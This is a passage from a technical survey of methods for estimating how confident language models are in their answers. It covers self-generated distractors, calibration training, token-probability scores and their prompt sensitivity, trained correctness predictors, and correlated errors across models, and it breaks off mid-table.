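Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose a correction based on rival answers. They argue that a model which knows little about a subject becomes suggestible, so it gives high confidence to whatever answer the tester puts in front of it. The method has four steps:

1. Have the model generate several rival answers, called distractors.
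2. Ask for its confidence in each answer separately.
3. Add up the figures. Only one answer can be right, so a total above 100% is a sign of overconfidence.
4. If the total is above 100%, divide the original confidence by it.

In symbols, if *c*<sub>0</sub> is the confidence in the original answer and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the confidence in rival *j*, the corrected figure is:

$$p = \frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_j w_j c_j\right)}$$

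Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to Sugeno, 60% to one rival answer and 30% to another. These total 180%, and dividing by that total lowers the confidence in Sugeno to 50%. A small entailment model sets the weights *w<sub>j</sub>*, which prevent double counting when two rivals mean the same thing or when a rival does not contradict the original answer.

The candidates need to be in separate requests because a model that sees them all together can use arithmetic to make its figures add up to 100%, which hides the problem.

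The full method, called DINCo, averages the corrected figure with the answer frequency. On TriviaQA, it cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879. That version used token probabilities to measure confidence in each answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version that used only text on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, leaving out 86 that Gemini refused. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC:

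| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Several guesses with probabilities in one reply | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.535 / 0.566 |
| Answer frequency | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| Confidence corrected with rivals | 0.213 / 0.607 | 0.208 / 0.595 |
| Corrected confidence averaged with frequency | 0.161 / 0.605 | 0.079 / 0.697 |

The text-only version of DINCo had the lowest ECE on both models, but answer frequency had a better AUROC. A service that shows users a percentage might therefore prefer DINCo, while one that has to choose which answers to look up would do better with frequency. If the second service has graded questions, it can also rescale the frequency to improve calibration.

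### Combining several reports

A tester can also ask for an answer and a confidence several times and combine the results. One of Xiong and colleagues' methods gives more weight to confident replies:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{matching}} c_i}{\sum_{i\,\text{all}} c_i}$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence stated in reply *i*, and the sum in the numerator includes only the replies that match the chosen answer. If the answer is Sugeno in three replies, with confidences of 90%, 90% and 80%, and someone else in the other two, with confidences of 60% and 50%, the result is 260/370, or about 70%. Without weighting by confidence, it would be 3/5, or 60%.

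On GPT-4, with five replies per question, this weighting had a higher AUROC than simple frequency on five of six question sets. On the sixth, a set of maths problems, its AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than chance, so both methods averaged 0.669 across the six sets.

Another method ignores the stated confidences and finds the probabilities that best fit the order in which each reply lists its guesses. It reduced the average ECE from 0.120 to 0.069, with almost no change in AUROC. Like those for weighting, these results come mostly from reasoning tasks.

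Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence on short answers with agreement across three more attempts. DeepSeek's AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973, and Claude's fell from 0.937 to 0.926. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so either change could be due to chance. In four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude's, all three extra attempts supported the wrong answer, so agreement gave no sign of those mistakes.

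### Training for calibration

Developers can train a model to state better figures. One method, RLCR, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and the training makes those with higher rewards more likely. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A wrong answer scores −0.81 when given at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20% confidence. The scoring therefore favors stating low confidence when an answer is likely to be wrong.

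A model may rarely give low confidence figures during reinforcement learning. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies before training. Reinforcement learning uses only the replies a model generates, so a model that almost never gives 30% has little chance to learn when 30% would get a higher reward.

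Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and replace each reply's stated confidence with a target halfway between the percentage of replies that are right and that reply's score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 70% of the replies are right, the right ones get a confidence of 85% and the wrong ones 35%. They train on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. The model learns confidence from all the replies but reasoning only from the right ones.

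They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on eight other question sets, most of them factual. The averages were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

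The combination removed more than half of the calibration error without reducing accuracy, and the improvement carried over from maths to factual questions. An average gap of 18 percentage points is still large. CalibSFT alone also made the AUROC worse, so teaching a model to state lower confidence does not by itself teach it which answers are more likely to be wrong. Testers with only black-box access can't train a model this way, but they may benefit if its developer does.

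### Poor calibration can hide a useful ranking

Stated confidence can be useful despite these errors. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek for the probability in a second turn, its average confidence was 77.6%, well below its accuracy of 90.9%, and the ECE was 0.133. But the AUROC was 0.920, which means that right answers usually had higher confidence than wrong ones.

A service could use that ranking without trusting the percentages themselves. Accepting DeepSeek's answers in order of this confidence, highest first, gave an AURC of 0.012, compared with about 0.091 for a random order. With enough graded questions, the tester could also rescale the percentages to match the model's accuracy.

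Stated confidence can rank answers better than agreement among repeated attempts does. In Meyer and colleagues' test, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement across three extra attempts. Three attempts allow only four possible agreement scores, however, so 20 attempts might have narrowed the gap. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement did better on GPT-3.5's reasoning tasks, where agreement among five replies had an average AUROC of 0.730 and stated confidence had 0.564.

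Some models' stated confidence says little about whether their answers are correct. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy was nearly the same whether its stated confidence was low or high. Rescaling could lower its average confidence to match its accuracy, but every answer would then get almost the same figure. A tester who wants to use a model's stated confidence therefore needs to measure its AUROC first, on questions like the ones the service will receive.

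## Do estimates from text agree with token probabilities?

Answer frequency should largely agree with the model's probabilities, because at a temperature of 1 it estimates them. Stated confidence has no such link to them. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that intervening on a model's internal state just before the answer, where the answer's probabilities form, did not change the model's stated confidence. The signal behind the stated confidence appeared just after the answer.

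A tester needs token probabilities to compare both kinds of score on the same answer, but many commercial services withhold them. Researchers therefore use open models for this comparison. Anyone who runs an open model can compute the probability it assigns to any text, including an answer it did not write.

### Scoring an answer from its tokens

Suppose "Michio Sugeno" is four tokens long and a model gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99. The product is 0.68, the probability that the model writes exactly this text next. Products shrink as answers get longer, so a long right answer could look less reliable than a short wrong one. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

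$$s(y \mid x) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/n}$$

Here *x* is all the text before the answer, *y<sub>t</sub>* is token *t* of the answer, *y<sub>&lt;t</sub>* is the answer's tokens before *y<sub>t</sub>*, and *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. The example scores 0.91.

This normalised score is no longer the probability of the answer. A ten-token date scores 0.9 if each token has a probability of 0.9, but the model has only a 35% chance of writing the full date. The score also covers only one wording of the answer, whereas answer frequency counts "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" as the same answer.

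Some studies use only the first token's probability, which is enough when the answer is a letter in a multiple-choice test. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed both the letter's raw probability and its share of the total probability that the model gave to the answer letters. The share ignores any probability that went to spaces or to the opening words of an explanation.

All these scores depend on the prompt *x*. After a bare question, a chat model may be likely to begin with "The 2010 award went to", which leaves little probability for "Michio" as the first word, even if the model would go on to name Michio Sugeno. If the prompt also asks for only the name, the same answer can score far higher.

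### The same answer in different contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this matters in five open chat models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, the science set SciQ and four subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The models had to write short answers even when the original questions were multiple choice. Pairing each model with each question set gave 20 settings, with 734 to 1,155 answers in each.

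Each model first answered Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. Kim and Kang then changed the text before the answer and recomputed the token score, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. The table shows averages over the 20 settings.

| Text before the answer | Token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
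| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Answer-only instruction, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Original confidence prompt, "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 throughout. Stated confidence ranked the answers better than a token score computed after the bare question, but worse than one computed in the original prompt, so a study of the same answers could report either result depending on which prompt it used for the token score.

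Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.189 on average, more than the average gap of 0.145 after the bare question. The token score ranked answers better in the original prompt in all 20 settings.

The ECE gap shifted by 0.287, compared with an original gap of 0.304. The token score's average ECE only fell from 0.309 to 0.308 because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The average token score was above the model's accuracy in all 20 settings with the original prompt, but below it in 18 with the bare question. Higher scores are closer to accuracy when the model is usually right, so the original prompt gave better calibration in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below.

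The signal that performed better differed between the two contexts in eight settings under each measure. Kim and Kang counted only settings where the 95% interval for the gap between the signals excluded zero in both contexts.

### The answer-only prompt as a baseline

Most of the improvement in ranking came with the instruction to give only a short guess. When Kim and Kang used that instruction as the baseline instead of the bare question, switching to the confidence prompt changed the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and no reversal could be distinguished from statistical noise. Asking for a probability had little effect on ranking. With "Guess:" before the answer, the token score's AUROC was 0.759 without that request and 0.757 with it, although the request raised the average score from 0.663 to 0.732.

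An answer-only prompt is therefore a better baseline than a plain question, where the token score probably reflects how likely the model is to open with the answer at all. But the answer-only prompt isn't neutral either. Although neither prompt asks for confidence, with "Answer:" at the start of the reply they gave different results for which signal was better in four settings under ECE and three under AUROC.

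If a service uses the token score to decide whether to show an answer, Kim and Kang advise computing the score with the prompt that produced the answer. They also collected answers using the answer-only instruction. For those answers, the token score's AUROC was 0.775 when computed with that instruction, 0.730 with the confidence prompt and 0.573 with the bare question.

Answers to the confidence prompt score high under that prompt partly because the models always picked the most probable token, which favours an answer in the context that produced it. When the two prompts produced different answers, the one from the confidence prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other under the confidence prompt, but 0.121 lower under the answer-only instruction. The token score therefore depends on the prompt's wording, as the answer does.

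Thresholds and conversions don't carry over between prompts. When Kim and Kang fitted a conversion from token score to accuracy in one context and applied it in another, the Brier score worsened in every setting, by 0.05 to 0.15 on average depending on the method and direction of transfer.

### Grading rules

By default, Kim and Kang used the same two-way containment rule as Tran. Excluding TruthfulQA, where almost no answers matched exactly, switching to exact match cut accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%.

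After the bare question, stricter grading moved the ECE gap by 0.181 in favour of the token score. Token scores had been too low in nearly every setting, so lowering the measured accuracy brought it closer to them and further from the stated confidences. In the confidence prompt, both signals were already too high, so the calibration of both worsened by similar amounts and the gap moved by only 0.005. The AUROC gap moved by about 0.03 in either context. A strict grader can make token probabilities look better calibrated simply by rejecting more answers.

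Kim and Kang also gave the models the answer options for SciQ and MMLU and asked for a letter. In this setup, changing the context shifted the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal had the higher AUROC. The shift may have been so small because even the baseline prompt asked for only a letter.

### When the tester supplies the answer

In another test, Kim and Kang supplied the answer after "Guess:" and had the model generate only the probability. On TriviaQA, the model assigned 11.4 percentage points more confidence to the answer key's main wording than to the first alternative listed, although both were correct.

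Across all the question sets, the models' stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for the right answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question. It averaged 18% for answers taken from unrelated questions, so the models could reject absurd answers but barely distinguished between plausible ones. On questions they had got wrong, they rated their own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's, without being told who had written either. A service that uses stated confidence to check answers from another source would need to calibrate it on answers from that source.

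### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist. The second column gives the reason for each item and, where they measured it, the average shift in the gap.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The prompt and settings that produced the answer | Answers score higher in their own prompt |
| Whether the token score and label describe the model's own answer | Scoring the key's wording instead moved the ECE gap by up to 0.224 |
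| The full text before the scored answer, and where the answer starts | 0.287 in ECE, 0.189 in AUROC |
| The method of combining token probabilities | 0.05 to 0.06 in ECE, 0.03 to 0.07 in AUROC |
| The grading rule and answer format | Up to 0.181 in ECE |
| A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | ECE depends on accuracy |
| The ECE formula and its bins | At most 0.027 in ECE |
| Intervals for the gap | Five of 13 apparent AUROC reversals were not clear of noise |
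| The source and exact wording of any supplied answer | 11.4 points of stated confidence between two correct wordings |

Earlier studies often left out some of this context. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 studies that compared stated confidence with token probabilities, covering 15 methods. The studies described the context fully for 11 of the methods, of which six used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and five used one that did. Tian and colleagues, whose study is usually cited as evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated, had no token probabilities for some models and estimated them from ten sampled answers. These differences may explain part of the disagreement in the literature.

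### Probabilities over a list of possible answers

Another way to reduce the effect of wording is to average over it. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested this on 7,731 facts, such as the country where a person died. The models didn't write answers. For each fact, software put every candidate into a sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", and computed the probability of the whole sentence. Each candidate's confidence was its share of the total:

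$$c_k = \frac{P(\text{sentence}_k)}{\sum_j P(\text{sentence}_j)}$$

Kissling and colleagues took the candidate with the largest share as the model's answer, and repeated this with five wordings of each fact. If Afghanistan has the largest share in four of them, with shares of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its agreement score is 4/5, or 0.8. Its averaged score is the sum of those four shares divided by five, or 0.6. A third score uses only one wording and subtracts the second-largest share from the largest.

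The table gives Brier scores for four of the models, where lower is better.

| Model | Share, one wording | Lead, one wording | Agreement, five wordings | Averaged share, five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.185 | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.110 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.155 | 0.146 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.187 | 0.168 | 0.191 | 0.110 |

Kissling and colleagues conclude that simple agreement is not enough. The averaged share did much better, but a tester who sees only text cannot compute it. Agreement, which needs only text, still did better than the single-wording share on all the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested.

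The one-wording and five-wording columns cover slightly different answers, because when the wordings disagreed, the method kept the answer with the lowest share. This favours answers with low scores, which are often wrong and so look well calibrated. The last two columns use the same answers, so they are safer to compare.

The study's third kind of evidence, "linguistic confidence", also differs from stated confidence. Kissling and colleagues inserted phrases such as "possibly", "certainly" or "I'm 75% confident that" into the sentences and recomputed the probabilities. "Possibly" improved calibration more consistently than the percentages did. "Certainly" made two Gemma 3 chat models less overconfident, though the word should have the opposite effect. These results show how models react to such phrases, so they can't show whether a model's own stated figure agrees with its probabilities.

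The fixed lists of candidates also limit the findings. Calibration depended on how many candidates were on the list, particularly for small models, and Kissling and colleagues don't expect their error figures to apply to questions without a list.

### Is token probability a good standard?

Token probabilities often aren't reliably calibrated in chat models, which weakens the case for treating them as the standard. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU for six base models and their chat versions. The table gives the ECE for four of them.

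| Model | Base | Chat version, no chat template | Chat version, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Over all six, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the chat template added 2.7, even though accuracy improved.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes that base models become calibrated because they are trained to raise the probability of the text that comes next. If a model gave 70% probability to answers that were right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its training score, so training tends to remove the error. This works only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Training that rewards preferred replies doesn't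 push the model towards calibration in this way.

The experiments mostly fit this account. Measured by answer frequency over 50 attempts, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, whether in a word or a sentence. Many chat models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example replies but not after further training on preferences between replies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that further training on examples restored calibration in Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning had damaged it.

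The damage can be larger on factual questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, using the length-normalised score. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 0.018 in the base model to 0.262 in the chat version, and the number of wrong answers with a score of at least 0.95 rose from 38 to 596. When they sampled such confident errors from the chat models ten more times, 68.4% came back with the same wrong answer, so checking whether answers repeat would have missed many of the errors that token probability missed.

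The size of the effect is uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, one table in the paper shows a 35-fold rise in confident errors and another shows a tenfold rise. The chat versions also got fewer questions right, which by itself raises ECE. The main comparison used different prompts for the two versions, so some of the increase may come from the context, as in Kim and Kang's tests. With identical prompts, the chat models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors, which suggests that post-training has a real effect.

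Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found the opposite for Qwen3. Its chat versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC than its base versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But these models wrote brief reasoning before they answered, and Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, so the score partly measures how predictable the reasoning is. The prompt also required a fixed format, which base models follow less well.

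Across the 80 models in that study, the doubt that a second model detected in phrases such as "probably" and "might" was a better signal than token probability or a stated number. It beat the next-best method by about 10% on both ECE and AUROC. Bare answers leave out most of those phrases.

Token scores have the practical advantage of avoiding the ties that occur when a model states its confidence in round numbers. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), this made them work better for detection tasks that allowed very few false alarms.

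### From open models to closed ones

The effect of context does not seem to disappear in larger models. Kim and Kang repeated their test on four larger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B, and the shift was at least as large. The shift was smaller in base models, at 0.140 in ECE and 0.137 in AUROC, although many of those models' replies were unusable. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) likewise found Llama 2's chat version more sensitive to rewording than its base version. Commercial chat models have also had post-training, so they probably share some of this sensitivity.

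Kim and Kang didn't test closed models or reasoning before the answer. After long reasoning, final-answer probabilities can cluster near 100%, so *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) added a request for a one-token answer to get a more useful reading.

The little evidence from closed models is indirect, because it comes from judging summaries rather than recalling facts. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to judge the quality of summaries. Stated confidence agreed better with human ratings in each newer generation, while scores from token probabilities fluctuated. On the GPT-5 models, stated confidence also held up better when the quality being judged was more subjective. The prompts may account for some of the difference, because the model was asked for a rating in the token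 method but had to argue both sides before giving a verdict in the stated-confidence method.

A tester can use graded questions to check whether a closed model's text-based estimates work without token probabilities, as in the SimpleQA test by Wang, Xiao and colleagues. Open models are more useful for finding out why an estimate fails. If Llama's stated confidence ranks its answers badly but its token score ranks them well, the model has useful information missing from its stated confidence, and a different prompt might bring it out. With a closed model, the tester can try other prompts but can't check whether the model has any such information.

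## Can other models or a trained predictor judge the answers?

A tester can also judge a model's answer by training a small predictor on the model's past answers and their grades, or by asking other models the same question and checking whether they agree. The predictor needs graded questions, and agreement helps only if the models make different mistakes.

### Training a predictor on past marks

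A predictor is trained on past answers, with their grades as labels. Its inputs, or features, can be the text of the question and answer, or numbers calculated from several replies. Once trained, it needs no answer key to estimate the probability that a new answer is right.

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, built their features from varied prompts. They repeated the question, translated it into French and back, and removed common words such as "the" and "to". They also reordered sentences and repeated those containing names, which mattered most for questions that came with a passage of text. From five replies to each kind of prompt, they calculated the number of different meanings and the average word overlap. Logistic regression then combined the features:

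$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k)}}$$

Here each *x* is a feature, and the weights β come from fitting the formula to 1,000 graded questions. With one feature, this is Platt scaling. With several features, it can also rank the answers better, which raises the AUROC.

The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA. Each of the first four rows shows results for a predictor trained on one model and applied to all four.

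| Predictor trained on | Llama 2 13B | Flan-UL2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Best method without training | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

A predictor trained on one of the four model families worked on the others, losing at most four points, even though the models had different short-answer prompts. For instance, Llama's prompt included two worked examples, while GPT-4's had none.

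This shows only that the ranking carries over to a new model. When a predictor judged the model it was trained on, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.01 to 0.05, compared with 0.03 to 0.10 for the best untrained method. Pedapati and colleagues didn't report ECE for the transferred predictors, so the percentages those predictors give for a new model could be wrong.

The gain was small for GPT-4, where the best untrained method, averaging five stated confidences, had an AUROC of 0.94. A predictor trained on only 250 graded questions did worse, at 0.92.

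The labels were also crude. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with the answer key, was above 0.3. Under the usual version of ROUGE that compares single words, "Michio Tanaka" would score 0.5 against "Michio Sugeno" and count as right. A predictor trained on such labels learns to predict grading errors as well as the model's errors.

### Predictors that read the answer

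*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) introduces APRICOT, a method that needs just one reply per question. A small language model reads the question and the answer and predicts the probability that the answer is correct. It is trained to predict the tested model's accuracy on a cluster of similar questions. If the Rosenblatt question fell into a cluster of six about engineering prizes and the tested model got three right, the training target would be 50%.

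On TriviaQA, APRICOT had an AUROC of 0.83 for Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, compared with 0.79 for the best alternative. For GPT-3.5, the AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.69. APRICOT was not the best-calibrated method, with ECEs of 0.09 for Vicuna and 0.06 for GPT-3.5. Ulmer and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model and did not test whether a predictor transfers to other models. The predictor did fairly well even when given only the question, so it partly learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

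Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, trained one predictor on the answers of several models. Their method, Calib-n, takes every model's answer to a question and estimates the probability that each is right, so it can learn that an answer no other model gave is less likely to be right. They tested 12 open models from five families, split into a group of seven small models and a group of five large ones.

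The averages below are for the five large models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Both predictors used the standard training method.

| Estimator | ECE, plain instruction | AUROC, plain instruction | ECE, worked examples | AUROC, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.422 | 0.711 | 0.266 | 0.595 |
| Predictor reading one model's answers | 0.057 | 0.621 | 0.126 | 0.697 |
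| Predictor reading five models' answers | 0.046 | 0.651 | 0.078 | 0.712 |

Giving the predictor the other models' answers improved both measures under both prompts, but with worked examples, nearly all the gain in AUROC came from one model, Mixtral. With the plain instruction, token probability ranked the answers better than either predictor, although its percentages were far too high.

The advantage of reading several models' answers also depended on the training method. With an alternative method that concentrates on the answers the predictor currently judges least accurately, the single-model version won 216 comparisons across the study, while the best multi-model version won 202. Calib-n has a fixed output for each model in its group, so it can't score a new model without retraining. The study didn't test it on an unseen model family.

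### One predictor for unfamiliar models

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) provides the clearest test on a new model family. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether a reply was right, given the question, the full reply and the name of the model that wrote it. The score is the probability that Qwen3-8B assigns to "yes". This method requires token probabilities from Qwen3-8B but only text from the model it judges.

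The training data were graded replies from eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to MMLU questions. The table compares this shared predictor with ones trained on a single model's replies. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Model judged | In the shared training data? | Predictor trained on this model alone | Shared predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.857 / 0.017 | 0.890 / 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 0.811 / 0.037 | 0.865 / 0.029 |
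| Qwen3-32B | No, but other Qwen models were | 0.876 / 0.022 | 0.877 / 0.029 |
| Phi-3-mini | No, and neither was its family | 0.853 / 0.026 | 0.876 / 0.017 |

The shared predictor was better at judging replies from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, than a predictor trained only on that model's replies. Across the eight models in the training data, the shared predictor's AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of the single-model predictors. Some of this gain may come from the extra data, because the shared predictor learned from about eight times as many graded replies as each single-model predictor.

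The shared predictor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, as good as a TriviaQA-trained predictor's, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. Rescaling with 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered the ECE to 0.031. A tester may therefore be able to use an existing predictor's ranking and need only a small graded set to correct its percentages.

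The replies averaged 198 tokens, and their phrasing helped the predictor, but bare answers lack that phrasing. With only the chosen option letter as input, the shared predictor still scored higher than the single-model one, 0.852 to 0.810.

To test whether a model is the best judge of its own answers, Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to judge their own and each other's answers. Qwen, which answered more questions correctly, judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. When neither model was shown the answer, the two did about equally well. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than having written the answer, which is a reason to have other models judge the answers.

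### Why agreement depends on independent errors

Suppose Models A and B each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Suppose also that they give the same wrong answer to one of those four questions. The table compares this pair with one whose errors are mostly shared. All the rates are invented.

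| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 77 |
| Only one right | 32 | 6 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3 | 2 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 15 |
| Accuracy when they agree | 64/65 = 98% | 77/92 = 84% |
| A's errors that disagreement catches | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| AUROC of agreement for A's answers | 0.88 | 0.61 |

When the models' errors are independent, agreement raises the chance that A's answer is right from 80% to 98%. When most errors are shared, agreement raises it only to 84%, although the models agree far more often. The increase is smaller because the models often give the same wrong answer. If they gave different wrong answers to each of the 17 questions they both get wrong in the right-hand column, every answer they agreed on would be right, even though they would still fail on the same questions.

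### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, versus 13% by chance.

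Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models making more similar errors. A tester who chooses two strong models to get good answers may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

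The overlap in errors varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. In the invented example, this fraction is 1/36, or 0.03, for independent errors and 15/23, or 0.65, for shared ones. For four real pairs on GPQA Diamond, it ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. In Ding's exploratory check, the two smaller pairs of GPT and Claude models also shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

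Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Part of the gap between the vote and the best model probably comes from counting weak and strong models' votes equally.

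These tests were all multiple-choice, where many models can pick the same plausible wrong option. Wrong names and dates can vary more, so agreement between models may be better evidence of correctness for short free answers.

A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used an open model to measure how improbable the tokens in another model's answer were. This is the length-normalised token score from the previous section, computed by a different model, so it also works on answers from a closed service. Its average AUROC on MMLU was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the answering model's own uncertainty.

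The results on closed-book TriviaQA were mixed. When Llama 8B checked the much smaller Llama 1B, the AUROC was 0.938, compared with 0.851 for Llama 1B's own token score. When Llama 8B checked Qwen 7B, which was nearly as accurate, the AUROC was 0.748, below the 0.793 for Qwen's own score. According to Gorbett and Jana, asking the second model for its own answer ranks answers better but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation. The difference in computation should be smaller for answers of only a few words.

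### Agreement about things that don't exist

Models can agree on an answer even when there is no fact to know. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families. One model invented a concept, wrote a four-option question about it and marked one option as correct. Another model, told to "give the answer only", then answered the question with the options shuffled. One example asks which two particles are involved in the Peterson interaction, which does not exist in physics.

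The answering models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When the writer had first written a paragraph about its invented concept, the figure rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. Models that match the writer's choice this often must also often match each other, so a tester counting agreement would take most of these answers to be reliable.

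Clues in the questions explain part of the result. The option marked as the answer was often the longest, especially in paragraph-based questions. The researchers themselves guessed the marked answer for 35% of the direct questions and 55% of the paragraph-based ones, well below the models' scores. Older models such as GPT-NeoX 20B did little better than chance, while base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the models' training data overlap. They do not suspect memorised text, because web searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the concepts.

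The effect is probably weaker without answer options. Four GPT models still gave some matching answers when they wrote their own, but the scoring also gave credit for matching one of the wrong options, and there was no chance level for comparison. Refusals gave some warning. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the direct questions, but it answered 87% of the paragraph-based questions, which most models rarely refused.

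### What these methods need

An answer-only prompt needs one model and no answer key. The outside methods need graded questions, access to more models, or both:

| Method | Graded questions for training | Replies per new question | Tested on an unseen family? |
|---|---|---|---|
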